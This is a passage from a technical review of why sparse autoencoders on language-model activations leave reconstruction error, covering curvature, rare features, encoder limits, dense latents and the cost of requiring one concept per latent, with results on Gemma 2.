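A simple geometric argument shows how slowly tiling can reduce the squared error. Cover a curved manifold with small flat patches, as a mirror ball covers a sphere with flat mirrors. At a distance r from the centre of a patch, the surface has bent away by about ½ × curvature × r². The squared error therefore grows as curvature² × r⁴. If n patches cover a manifold with m dimensions, the size of each patch shrinks as n^(−1/m), which gives

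squared error ∝ curvature² · n^(−4/m)

A circle of radius 1 has m = 1. The best straight pieces for four equal arcs leave an average squared error of 0.0077, and those for eight arcs leave 0.00052. This is 15 times less, close to the factor of 16 that the formula gives for small patches. More dimensions make the improvement much slower:

| Dimensions, m | Exponent, 4/m | Error removed by doubling the patches |
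|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 94% |
| 2 | 2 | 75% |
| 8 | 0.5 | 29% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 16% |
| 25 | 0.16 | 10% |

The manifold's dimension m determines how quickly the error falls with width, and its curvature multiplies the error at every width. Doubling the curvature quadruples the error. For a 16-dimensional manifold, compensating for this takes 256 times as many patches. Over the range of widths that people can train, a large curvature could easily make the error seem to level off above zero, although the formula goes to zero with increasing width for any finite m.

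*Learning Manifolds with K-Means and K-Flats* (Canas, Poggio and Rosasco, 2012) makes this argument rigorous. It proves error bounds based on the n^(−4/m) rate for flat patches fitted to samples from a smooth manifold, compared with only n^(−2/m) when a single point represents each region. The bounds for flat patches depend on curvature averaged over the manifold, so a small, sharply bent region has a limited effect on them.

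Too many pieces can also raise the error when data is scarce. With two training points from a 100-dimensional sphere, one centre placed between them has an expected squared error of about 1.5 on new points, while placing a centre on each gives about 2. This overfitting is another reason to interpret the errors of very wide, briefly trained dictionaries with caution.

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, had earlier proposed the exponent 4/m to explain how a neural network's loss falls as its number of parameters grows. In the allocation model, it would mean that β = 4/m, so latents accumulate on a manifold only if m is larger than 4/α, which is 8 if α is 0.5 and 25 if α is 0.16. Circles and surfaces such as those for weekdays and colours have far fewer dimensions, so SAEs should fit them quickly and have latents left for other features.

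This argument assumes an idealised case in which every patch has its own latents, m for its directions and one for its position. A real SAE can reuse a latent in many patches, and n latents can form far more than n combinations, so its error might fall faster than n^(−4/m). The formula shows how curvature can slow the improvement from adding latents, but it isn't a lower limit on the error.

### Geometry across the layers of Gemma 2

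Zaher and colleagues tested whether geometry predicts how SAEs scale in real models. They used 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, which reconstruct the residual stream at 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. For each layer, they estimated four quantities from 50,000 activations and measured the SAEs' errors on separate text.

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which an activation can vary locally. It is estimated by comparing the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours, because these distances tend to be more similar in higher dimensions. Curvature is measured by fitting one flat patch to a point's 30 nearest neighbours and another to its 200 nearest, then recording how much more variance the larger patch misses. Tangent variation is the angle between flat patches fitted at neighbouring points. Heterogeneity is how much the intrinsic dimension differs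 from point to point.

They then compared these quantities with each layer's width exponent at k = 50. Because most layers have SAEs of only two suitable widths, the exponents come from curves without a floor. Curvature was the best single predictor of the exponent, accounting for 98% of the variation between layers in the smaller model and 93% in the larger one. More curved layers had smaller exponents, so their SAEs gained less from extra width. A formula fitted to one model also predicted the other's exponents well, although the two models belong to the same family.

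Curvature and exponent both change smoothly through the network, so they could be correlated just because both depend on depth. To check this, Zaher and colleagues removed a block of adjacent layers and the layer on either side of it, fitted their formulas to the remaining layers, and predicted the exponents in the block. They compared the predictions from geometry with those from several curves that used only depth. In the table, an R² of 1 means a perfect prediction, and a negative value means a prediction worse than always guessing the average.

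| Predictor | Held-out R², 2B | Held-out R², 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, best curve tested | −0.29 | 0.18 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Curvature | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Dimension and curvature together | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| All four measures | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The most flexible depth curve explained 99% of the variation when fitted to every layer, but it failed on layers left out of the fit, where geometry did much better. The comparison somewhat favours geometry, because geometry is measured inside the missing block, while the depth curve is fitted only to layers outside it. Those measurements evidently contain useful information, but another property measured there might have predicted the exponents just as well, and all the competing predictors were functions of depth. A stronger test would include how unevenly variance is spread across directions, which also affects how easily an SAE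 can reconstruct activations.

Geometry and depth are closely linked. Geometry didn't predict the small remainder left by a flexible curve in depth, and depth didn't predict what geometry left unexplained. Zaher and colleagues also shifted the exponents along the layers in every possible way, which keeps both profiles smooth but misaligns them. The true alignment fit better than every shifted version, giving p-values of 0.038 and 0.024, the lowest possible with so few layers.

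The link with curvature may reflect flattening more than the underlying rate. In the three layers of the smaller model with fitted floors, the exponents fell as curvature rose only when the fitted curves did not include a floor. The fitted floors also rose with both dimension and curvature. But each model has only three such layers, and unrelated rankings would agree in both models by chance one time in 36.

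Unequal training also adds uncertainty. The exponents for the larger model come mostly from comparing SAEs with 16,000 and 128,000 latents, and the wider SAEs had only about half the training they needed under the n^0.65 rule. Zaher and colleagues argue that this affects the size of the exponents but not their relation to geometry. Their argument holds only if the missing training hurts every layer about equally. If SAEs learn more slowly on strongly curved layers, stopping early would lower the exponents most in those layers.

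### Synthetic manifolds

A second experiment by Zaher and colleagues avoids these problems by using artificial data. They built 150 manifolds in a 128-dimensional space, each from a flat region with 4 to 16 dimensions. They left 13 flat and bent the rest with random waves, choosing the height of the waves, and so the curvature, independently of the dimension. For each manifold, they trained TopK SAEs with 256 to 4,096 latents and k = 32, using the same stopping rule at every width.

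| Share of variation explained by | Rate of improvement with width | Error at 4,096 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension alone | 82% | 23% |
| Curvature alone | 9% | 51% |
| Both | 90% | 76% |

Dimension mainly determined how fast the error fell, and curvature mainly determined how much error remained at the largest width. The SAEs reconstructed the flat manifolds almost perfectly. The formula curvature² · n^(−4/m) predicts this pattern, since the dimension m is in the exponent and curvature is in the multiplier. The error in that formula approaches zero as n grows, so the experiment supports the geometric explanation of slow improvement but is not evidence of a permanent error.

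These percentages cover only the curved manifolds with at least seven dimensions. At any point, a manifold with m dimensions can bend in up to m(m+1)/2 directions in addition to its own m. With six dimensions, this makes up to 27 directions, which 32 active latents can cover, but with seven it makes up to 35, which is too many. The layers of Gemma 2 with fitted floors have an estimated 15 to 26 dimensions, so they could need between 135 and 377 directions, far more than 50 active latents can cover.

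Zaher and colleagues argue in an appendix, though not in their conclusion, that this mismatch leaves an error that widening the dictionary cannot remove if k is fixed. They overlook that different activations can use different sets of latents. As the dictionary widens, each set covers a smaller region, and the bend within that region shrinks towards zero.

The artificial manifolds may also be harder to fit than real activations of the same dimension, because each one curves as a single object that doesn't split into simpler parts. Suppose an activation is the sum of ten points that vary independently, each on a circle in its own subspace. These activations form a ten-dimensional manifold, and covering it as a single object with eight arcs per circle would take 8¹⁰ patches, or about a billion. An SAE that treats each circle separately needs latents for only 80 arcs, and its error falls at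 the fast rate for one dimension. How much a layer's intrinsic dimension slows an SAE's improvement therefore depends on whether the layer's activations split into simpler parts.

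## What the remaining error contains

Rare features and curvature are guesses about what a dictionary misses. A more direct approach is to examine the error itself, the vector left after subtracting the reconstruction from the activation at each token. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) did this for public SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B and found that much of the error is predictable.

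### Linear and nonlinear error

They used about 247,000 activations from ordinary text and took the same steps for each SAE:

1. Compute the error e = x − x̂ for every activation.
2. On 150,000 of the activations, fit the matrix M that best predicts e from x.
3. On the other 97,000, call Mx the linear error and the rest, e − Mx, the nonlinear error.
4. Divide the squared nonlinear error by the variance of the activations. The result is the nonlinear FVU, the share of the variance that neither the SAE nor the matrix explains.

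The small dictionary from the start, with latents pointing right, left, up and down and k = 1, illustrates the two parts of the error. Suppose the activations are (4, 1), (4, −1), (−4, 1) and (−4, −1). The SAE keeps the horizontal part of each activation and drops the vertical part, so the error is the vertical part. A matrix can extract this part from the activation exactly, so all the error is linear.

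Suppose the data also includes (1, 4), (1, −4), (−1, 4) and (−1, −4), for which the SAE drops the horizontal part instead. The squared error is still 1 on every token, but no matrix can copy the second number on some tokens and the first number on others. The best matrix predicts only 6% of the error, and the other 94% is nonlinear. Nonlinear error therefore doesn't have to come from nonlinear features. Each activation here is a sum of two directions in the dictionary, and the error arises because the SAE allows only one latent where the activation needs two.

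In the real SAEs, the matrix predicted 15% to 72% of the variance of the error vector, and less when the SAE was wider or had a larger k. Part of the predicted error was shrinkage, since the reconstructions were about 10% too short. If it were all shrinkage, the predicted error would be parallel to the activation, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.5.

The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction. A linear probe on the activation explained 70% to 95% of the variation in squared error across tokens, though less in the first few and last few layers. Tokens with high error under a small SAE also tended to have high error under a large one.

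The apparent floor depends mostly on how the nonlinear part of the error changes with width. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant as the dictionary widened at fixed k, and it fell as k rose. In four other layers, two from each model, it fell somewhat with width, although few SAEs were available there. The nonlinear error is therefore roughly constant with width in certain middle layers, but not in general.

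For layer 20 of the larger model, Engels and colleagues also fitted a curve to the total error, and the curve's floor lies above the nonlinear error. If both trends continued, some linear error would remain at any width. That conclusion depends on extrapolating two curves, so it has the same problems as any fitted floor.

### How the two parts differ

Engels and colleagues tested whether the split is meaningful on an SAE with about 16,000 latents and k near 60, whose error is about half linear and half nonlinear. They trained a new SAE on each part. The new SAEs left an FVU of about 0.54 on the linear error and 0.59 on the nonlinear error. A language model's descriptions of the new latents predicted their activity about five percentage points better for the linear part.

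A further test measures how well a linear probe predicts the squared length of each part of the error. A linear probe can do this if the vector is a sum of perpendicular features that are either on or off. For example, if two features have strengths 3 and 2, a probe that adds 9 when the first is on and 4 when the second is on is right for every combination. Across 329 SAEs, the probes did notably worse on the nonlinear error than on the linear error.

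Engels and colleagues infer that the nonlinear part contains fewer features that a wider SAE could still learn. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the linear error is by definition a matrix M times the activation. If the activation is a sum of features along directions wᵢ, the linear error is a sum of the same features along directions Mwᵢ, including features the SAE has already learned. The linear error would therefore look like a sum of features in these tests even if the SAE had missed none.

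The nonlinear error also has structure, since a new SAE could explain 41% of it, an FVU of 0.59. If that SAE had the same width and sparsity as the original, its FVU on white noise in this model's 3,584 dimensions would be at least 0.73. Uneven variance across directions could account for some of the difference.

When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions recovered roughly in proportion to the size of that part. An explanation that omits the nonlinear error therefore leaves out something the model uses.

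### Features too rare to learn

Engels and colleagues call all the unexplained variance "dark matter". Chris Olah of Anthropic had used the term in July 2024 for something narrower, features so rare that dictionary learning may never find them. Anthropic's largest SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but the model had also learned about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such places, and so that there were at least a hundred times as many features in all.

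Other gaps suggest the same thing. Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs in this SAE, although Claude could list all the boroughs. But a model doesn't need a separate feature for each thing it represents. It could represent a coffee shop by combining features for cafés, the neighbourhood and the words in the shop's name, in which case the SAE wouldn't be missing a feature for that shop.

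Olah thinks rare features could make up most of a model's features but matter less because they are rare. Under the power law with α = 0.16, learning a hundred times as many features would only about halve the removable error. Olah leaves open whether a much more efficient method could find the rare features.

If missing features cause much of the linear error, an SAE should do better on text that needs fewer features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) trained SAEs of the same widths as Gemma Scope's general-purpose SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. At similar k, the medical SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more variance, and a smaller share of their remaining error was linear.

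The medical SAEs have the same width and k as the general ones, so they achieve this gain without using more bits, but only on medical text. Part of the gain may come from the uniform format of the questions, which the medical SAEs saw throughout training and the general ones did not. Covering every subject this way would take many dictionaries, which would increase the total number of latents to label.

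### A weak encoder

An SAE can have the right dictionary and still activate the wrong latents. Its encoder computes every latent's strength in a single pass, with one set of weights per latent. Sparse coding, the older method, searches for a good code separately for each activation. The amortisation gap is the difference between the code the encoder returns and the best code available. For this reason, *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes an SAE as a low-compute approximation to sparse coding.

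A small example shows why one pass is not enough. Take three directions in a plane, right (1, 0), up (0, 1) and down-left (−1, −1), with at most two active and no negative strengths. Every point then has exactly one code:

| Point | Code | Correct strength of "right" | First number, x₁ | Difference, x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 2 right + 3 up | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| (1, −1) | 2 right + 1 down-left | 2 | 1 | 2 |

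The strength of "right" equals x₁ when "up" is active and x₁ − x₂ when "down-left" is active. A single latent can't compute both because it has only one set of weights, but an encoder with another layer could.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an encoder made of one linear map and one nonlinear function must fail on some sparse signals. The proof assumes that the signals have two or more active features and are in superposition, and that a slower method could recover all of them exactly. The theorem doesn't give the size of the failure, and real activations may not be exactly sparse.

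Their experiments give some idea of the size. In simulations with 16 features in 8 dimensions, sparse coding matched the true strengths more than 10% better than an SAE did, and the gap grew in a larger simulation. On layer 9 of GPT-2 small, they compared an ordinary ReLU SAE with one whose encoder had a hidden layer, both with 16,896 latents. The larger encoder reduced the normalised error from 0.061 to 0.055 and the average k from 35.7 to 31.1. At 7 bits per strength, it used about 95 fewer bits per token and had 10% less error, so the improvement clearly holds at equal bits.

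The result for sparse coding on the same layer was less clear, with an error of 0.070 and about 19 latents above a small threshold. O'Neill and colleagues say they had not optimised it for data on this scale. They also found the latents from the larger encoder easier to interpret, with a median score of 0.83 against about 0.6 for the other two methods. This finding weakens the worry that a more powerful encoder would produce unnatural features, although the reason for the improvement is unclear.

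Engels and colleagues tested how much of the error in Gemma Scope comes from the encoder. They kept each dictionary but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, which builds up a code step by step, and left the number of active latents for each token unchanged. The total FVU fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear FVU hardly changed. They suspect that gradient pursuit mainly corrected easy errors such as shrinkage.

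The encoder may cause more than 3% to 5% of the error, because gradient pursuit is a greedy method that can miss the best code, and the dictionary had adapted to the weak encoder during training. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) separates these effects on artificial data. Better inference on an SAE's frozen dictionary did not close the gap to sparse coding that had learned its own dictionary. The weak encoder may therefore add error mainly by making the SAE learn a worse dictionary, which replacing the encoder after training can't fix.

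The loss in performance also depends on the type of dictionary. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies dictionaries whose directions have only a few nonzero numbers each. With seven nonzero numbers per direction, a step-by-step search recovered an extra 7% of the model's lost performance on Qwen2.5-3B and 12% on Llama 3.2 1B. These gains closed most of the shortfall relative to larger decoders.

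A better search can lower the error without producing a better explanation. Shi and colleagues describe simulations in which step-by-step encoders reconstructed well but scored poorly on recovering the true features. The encoders had used accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error.

### Noise in the activations

A language model computes its activations exactly from the text, so noise here means variation too irregular for a dictionary to exploit. Gao and colleagues suggested that such noise is one cause of the floor they found, and the coding bound shows that it could also produce a very slow decline. Engels and colleagues split the error into linear and nonlinear parts, and this noise falls mostly in the linear part.

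The activation includes noise. If the SAE leaves this noise out, the matrix can copy it from the activation along any direction that carries little else. For example, if the noise has a variance of 1 in every direction, the matrix predicts all of the noise along a direction with no features, but only a tenth of it along a direction where features contribute a variance of 9.

Engels and colleagues checked this with artificial activations made from an SAE's own reconstructions. They hid some latents to imitate missing features and added Gaussian noise to both the activations and the reconstructions. The activation noise showed up almost entirely as linear error that remained at large widths (correlation 0.98), and the reconstruction noise showed up as nonlinear error (correlation 0.90).

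This suggests that the nonlinear error comes mainly from inaccuracies that the SAE introduces, such as wrong strengths or slightly wrong directions. This error would stay roughly constant if each active latent contributed its own inaccuracy, because k is fixed. This reading is plausible, but the method works only on suitable data. When Engels and colleagues built the activations from random directions, the estimated nonlinear error rose and fell as they hid more features, even without noise.

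Some of the nonlinear error also comes from identifiable sources in the network. SAE reconstructions of the components that feed into the layer predicted 4% to 14% of it, which would not be possible if the error were pure noise. The layer's own reconstruction predicted 50%, but Engels and colleagues warn that the nonlinear error is partly a function of that reconstruction, so the figure may mislead.

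### Directions that are almost always in use

Sparse explanations poorly suit information that the model needs on most tokens. Many SAEs contain dense latents, usually defined as those active on more than 10% of tokens. Some researchers have considered these latents artefacts and tried to train SAEs without them. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense latents come from the SAE or from the activations.

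A new SAE trained on activations from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B learned almost no dense latents after the directions spanned by the existing dense latents were removed. When directions spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents were removed instead, dense latents appeared again. The result was the same for two dictionary widths, which is good evidence that the activations themselves contain dense information.

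Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents. Some of the ones they explain track the position in a sentence or paragraph, which a model always needs to predict punctuation. Others promote words with a certain first letter or control how confident the model is about the next token. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the unexplained latents are mixtures of sparse features.

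Dense latents often come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, one for each sign of a single quantity. Such a pair occupies one of the k places on most tokens. With 16,384 latents, recording the active latent's index takes 14 bits each time, although the pair is nearly always present and its sign needs only one bit. A few fixed directions outside the sparse code would carry the same information without any indices. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a small dense channel like this.

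Such a channel should lower the error for the same number of bits, because it frees places in the sparse code and saves the bits needed to name them. But someone would still have to explain numbers active on every token. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-2 SAEs with many dense latents, at k = 512, had noticeably less interpretable features, though they describe this as an informal impression.

### Dictionaries of another form

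If single-direction latents cause the remaining error, a different kind of dictionary should leave less of it. Researchers have tried several kinds, but few have measured how many bits they require.

Hierarchical dictionaries, such as Matryoshka SAEs and the one in *Tree SAE* (2026), arrange broad and narrow features in levels. In a benchmark that Shi and colleagues describe, a Matryoshka SAE led on five of eight measures but ranked only in the middle on error at a given k. Its advantage is the quality of its latents. A tree could save bits even if the error doesn't fall, as in the earlier example of animals and birds.

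Grouped dictionaries, such as the blocks of directions that Fel and colleagues tested on a vision model, are the clearest case of a different form of explanation that uses fewer bits, though the saving is only an estimate.

Bilinear autoencoders replace directions with quadratic functions of the activation. For example, a latent can compute x₁² + x₂², which is constant on a circle, so it can detect the whole circle at once. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions on Qwen 3.5 0.8B. Latents that each combined several squared directions reconstructed better than those with only one, and unrestricted quadratic latents did best.

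That ordering fits the evidence for multidimensional features, but it doesn't show that these autoencoders need fewer bits. The latent for a circle gives only the radius, so specifying an activation's position on the circle takes more numbers. The autoencoders also reconstruct the products of pairs of coordinates, which are the same for x and −x, and they control sparsity with a penalty instead of a fixed k. Dooms and colleagues correct their TopK baseline for the different target, but they don't compare the methods at equal k in the usual sense or at equal bits.

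Ordinary SAEs also treat each token separately, although neighbouring tokens share a lot of information. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that combining up to 500 preceding activations could reproduce as much as 80% of an activation's variance. Some of that would be expected even without shared information, since any 500 independent directions in 2,304 dimensions capture about 22% of the variance of white noise. The paper also reports that activations occupy more dimensions later in a text, so using the same k for every token is a poor choice.

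Their alternative splits an activation into a part predictable from the context and a sparse part for what is new. On web text its normalised error was 0.139, the same as for a BatchTopK SAE. It did slightly better than the SAE on stories and slightly worse on code. These results also don't show a saving in bits, because the current activation determines which earlier tokens the prediction uses. A receiver with only the earlier tokens couldn't know which ones to use unless that information was also sent.

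*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) comes closer to a real saving in bits. It uses the past strengths of latents to correct the reconstruction of later activations. The correction lowered the error on new text only when the tokens were in their natural order. It needs no extra bits per token because a receiver has already decoded those strengths.

Context can also shorten the message without changing k or the error. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains latents to change more smoothly over a passage. With 16,384 latents, naming the same latent on each of 50 consecutive tokens takes 700 bits. Naming it once and adding six bits for how long it stays active takes 20 bits, although the message must still include the latent's strength on each token.

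| Change | Lower error at equal k? | Lower error at equal bits? |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder with a hidden layer | Yes, even at lower k | Yes, on one layer of GPT-2 small |
| Nested dictionaries | No, middle of the ranking | Not tested |
| Blocks of directions | Depends on whether k counts blocks or directions | Yes, by estimate, on a vision model |
| Quadratic latents | No matched comparison | Not tested |
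| Separate predictable part | About the same error | Not tested |
| Correction from past latents | Yes, in natural text | Probably, since the receiver has them |

### Limits of the data and of the method

Most of these causes are limits of the method. An encoder trained with an extra layer already does better, a dense channel could carry the information needed for every token, and past tokens could supply some of the information that each new message now repeats. The constant nonlinear error in some middle layers is also a limit of the method if it consists mainly of the SAE's own inaccuracies. This error stayed constant when researchers widened the same kind of SAE, but that is weak evidence about how much error another kind would leave.

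Rare features are an intermediate case, because the amount of training text limits how many of them even a very wide dictionary can learn.

No dictionary could describe irregular variation in the activations in few bits, so the error it causes would be a limit of the data, although more bits would still reduce it. Nobody has measured how much of this noise there is. Splitting the error into linear and nonlinear parts can't separate it out, because most of it falls in the same part as the error from missing features. The two differ only in that the error from missing features disappears as the dictionary widens, so telling them apart again depends on an error floor that researchers have to extrapolate.

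## The cost of requiring one concept per feature

A better encoder or a different kind of dictionary can lower the error and still leave latents that nobody can interpret. An SAE can reconstruct accurately with few latents because it packs several concepts into each one. Mencattini and colleagues compare this with image compression, where a compressed image can have a small file size and low squared error but still look bad. They ask how much removing polysemanticity increases the rate or distortion.

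### A budget for polysemanticity

Their measure assumes that we know the true concept directions v₁, v₂ and so on. If dᵢ is the direction of latent i, then

P = the average over all latents of 1 − (the largest cos²(dᵢ, vⱼ) for any concept j)

A latent that points exactly along one concept contributes 0 to the average, and one that points halfway between two perpendicular concepts contributes ½. Two latents that point exactly along the same concept each contribute 0, so P doesn't measure redundancy.

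The rate-distortion-polysemanticity function is the lowest rate that meets a budget for each of the other two quantities:

R*(D₀, P₀) = the minimum average k, over all SAEs with squared error at most D₀ and polysemanticity at most P₀

Mencattini and colleagues prove that tightening P₀ can never lower this rate or the smallest error possible at a given rate. Both results follow from the definition, because a tighter P₀ leaves fewer SAEs to choose from, and the best of a smaller set can't beat the best of a larger one. The same would hold for any extra requirement, however arbitrary. The theorem also allows the rate and error to stay the same, so the interesting question is how much they increase.

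### Two concepts and one active latent

Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1. Each occurs alone with probability a, and they occur together with probability b. The SAE has two latents and no offset, and it can activate only one latent at a time.

If each latent stands for one concept, the SAE perfectly reconstructs either concept when it occurs alone. When both occur, it reconstructs only one, so the average squared error is b. If the second latent instead points halfway between the concepts, the SAE makes an error only when the second concept occurs alone. The mixed latent then recovers half of that concept's squared length, so the average error is a/2. Mixing therefore gives a lower error when b > a/2.

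An even mixture isn't the best choice, though. If the second latent tilts by an angle φ from its own concept towards the other, the error is a·sin²φ + b(1 − sin 2φ), which is lowest when tan 2φ = 2b/a. The best pair of latents is therefore slightly mixed whenever the concepts ever occur together. With a = 20%:

| Second latent | Error if b = 5% | Error if b = 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | 0.050 | 0.150 |
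| Evenly mixed (P = 0.25) | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Best tilt (13° and 28°) | 0.038 | 0.070 |

With a third latent, the SAE can keep both pure latents and add an evenly mixed one. This reduces the error to zero, but P is still 1/6. A dictionary limited to pure latents has an error of b, however many it contains. The conflict between purity and zero error disappears only when two latents can be active at once.

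The same reasoning shows that requiring one concept per latent can put a floor on the error at fixed k. If every latent is pure and the concepts are perpendicular, k active latents can represent at most k concepts. With 60 concepts present on every token and k = 50, ten are always missing, however wide the dictionary is. Raising k removes this error. Without the purity requirement, the smallest possible error at fixed k falls slowly to zero as the dictionary widens.

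### Counting the extra latents

To calculate the cost, Mencattini and colleagues assume that concepts are perpendicular and either on or off, that the SAE has no offsets, and that each latent adds a sum of concepts with weights of 0 or 1. The last assumption rules out tilts and partial strengths. In the two-latent example, it raises the threshold for mixing from b > a/2 to b > a.

Under these assumptions, the best pure dictionaries obey a simple identity:

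distortion + rate = average number of active concepts

For each active concept, a pure dictionary either uses one active latent to represent it or misses it, which adds 1 to the squared error. Mixed dictionaries can do better. With a = 20% and b = 15%, an average of 0.70 concepts are active. The three-latent dictionary reconstructs everything with an average k of 0.55, while a pure dictionary needs 0.70, or 27% more.

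The pure dictionary is more readable and has more active latents than the three-latent dictionary, but its message is shorter. With a separate code for each latent, the pure dictionary takes 1.87 bits per token and the three-latent dictionary takes 2.05. The three-latent dictionary works like the one in the earlier splitting example, whose message could be longer or shorter depending on how often the two features occurred together.

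Mencattini and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs on 20 artificial concepts in six dimensions, with about 0.6 concepts active on average. They varied k from 1 to 8 and the strength of a penalty on mixed latents. As expected, lower polysemanticity came with higher error or a higher k. The experiment supports the general trend but doesn't test the identity, because twenty directions can't all be perpendicular in six dimensions.

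In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) measure the added error more clearly, using artificial data with 50 perpendicular features, of which 11 are active on average. With k = 5, a trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features had 4.88, nearly 80% more. They prove that when k is too low, the true dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it. At k = 11, the trained SAE learned the true features, so requiring one concept per feature added no error.

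Anyone who compared dictionaries by their error at k = 5 would therefore reject the correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso believe that most SAEs in use have too small a k. Their evidence from Gemma 2 2B is indirect, because nobody knows how many features are active in a real model. They choose the k at which the latents' directions overlap least, and this value coincided with the best results at predicting concepts from a few latents. A larger k isn't always safer, because in the artificial data a k of 18 also produced mixed latents.

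### Absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a latent in a Gemma 2 2B SAE that seems to mean "starts with S". It is active on most such words but not on "short". A latent that responds to the word "short" is active instead, and its direction includes part of the "starts with S" direction. When they removed that part, switching off the "short" latent no longer significantly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. They call this absorption because the specific latent has absorbed the general concept.

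Absorption happens when one concept occurs only together with another. In the simplest simulation, a general concept is present in 25% of samples and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. Two pure latents represent these concepts with an average k of 0.30. Absorption lowers k to 0.25 and the reconstruction is still perfect, so requiring pure latents here increases the rate without improving the reconstruction.

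With a separate code for each latent, absorption also shortens the message, from 1.10 to 1.01 bits. But a tree like the earlier one for animals and birds takes 0.99 bits and keeps both latents pure. Absorption therefore results from counting active latents, and a better way of counting could remove the incentive for it.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Absorption was more common in wider SAEs and in those with a smaller k. Their measure counts only cases in which the general latent is completely off and a single other latent clearly takes over, so it probably underestimates how common absorption is.

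### Hedging

A dictionary with too few latents mixes concepts for a different reason. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) study an SAE with only one latent. Suppose a general concept occurs alone on 30% of samples and together with a specific one on another 10%. A latent that represents only the general concept has an average squared error of 0.10. Tilting it 17° towards the specific concept lowers the error to 0.07. They call this hedging. In this example, the higher error is the only penalty for keeping the latent to one concept.

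Mencattini and colleagues conclude that joint occurrence, rather than correlation, causes mixing. In their example with three concepts and two latents, merging concepts i and j beats leaving out i if i is present on more than half of the tokens that contain j. Two uncorrelated concepts that are each present on 60% of tokens would meet this condition.

That conclusion probably depends on their assumption that the SAE has no offsets. When Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE with an offset on two independent concepts, the latent learned only one of them, and the offset absorbed the other's average. When the concepts occurred together less often than chance would predict, the latent included a negative amount of the second concept, which joint occurrence alone can't explain. SAEs normally have offsets, so correlation is probably a better predictor than joint occurrence of which concepts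 they mix.

To look for hedging in Gemma 2 2B, the same researchers added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training them, alongside copies with no added latents. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose some of the directions that the new ones learn. This happened at every width from 128 to 65,536, though much less in the wider SAEs. In a similar test with one added latent, the new latent responded to stylesheet links in web pages. The old latent that lost the most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links.

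Widening a dictionary therefore reduces hedging but increases absorption. Matryoshka SAEs have the opposite effect because their small inner dictionaries have to reconstruct activations on their own. Giving the inner dictionaries less weight in training improved several scores, but no single weighting removes both problems in general. Latents can also be purer without lower reconstruction error. On *SynthSAEBench*, where the true features are known, Matryoshka SAEs recovered them best despite reconstructing activations poorly.

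### Testing the metrics of interpretability

Real language models don't come with a list of concepts, so researchers measure polysemanticity with indirect scores, many of which *SAEBench* (2025) collects. Mencattini and colleagues tested nine of these scores on pairs of Gemma SAEs in which one SAE was at least as good as the other on both k and error, and better on at least one. They argue that the better SAE should be at least as polysemantic, and they count a violation whenever it scores as less polysemantic. A random score would produce violations in half of the pairs.

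Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested some of the same scores on 35 SAEs trained on artificial data, where he could check how closely their directions matched the true features:

| Score | What it measures | Violations, TopK | Violations, ReLU | Correlation with true recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoInterp | How well a written label predicts a latent's activity | 89% | 99% | Not testable |
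| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing latents corrects a biased classifier | 61% | 86% | −0.64 to +0.65 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing latents harms only the intended classifier | 53% | 86% | −0.03 to +0.60 |
| Sparse probing | How well a few latents predict a concept | 35% | 71% | +0.48 to +0.87 |

The correlations vary with the task and the number of latents used. AutoInterp cannot be tested this way because artificial features have no meaning for a label to describe.

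AutoInterp does worst in the first test, but this is weak evidence against it. The theorem limits only the best SAE for a given budget, so two arbitrary SAEs don't have to follow it. In the two-concept example with b = 5%, the pure dictionary has lower error and is less polysemantic than the evenly mixed one at the same k, so even the true measure P would be counted as a violation on that pair. Pairs of SAEs with different widths could cause the same problem, because widening an SAE lowers its error at fixed k and also reduces hedging.

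The two tests differ on what a good score should do during training. In the first, polysemanticity should stay the same or rise, because training lowers the error at fixed k. Chanin expects a good score to improve, so he counts it against the two removal-based scores that they often got worse. His test is more convincing because it compares scores with known features, although its artificial data may not resemble a language model's activations closely enough. Sparse probing does best in both tests, but on the easiest tasks nearly every SAE scores above 99%, so it can't separate good SAEs from better ones.

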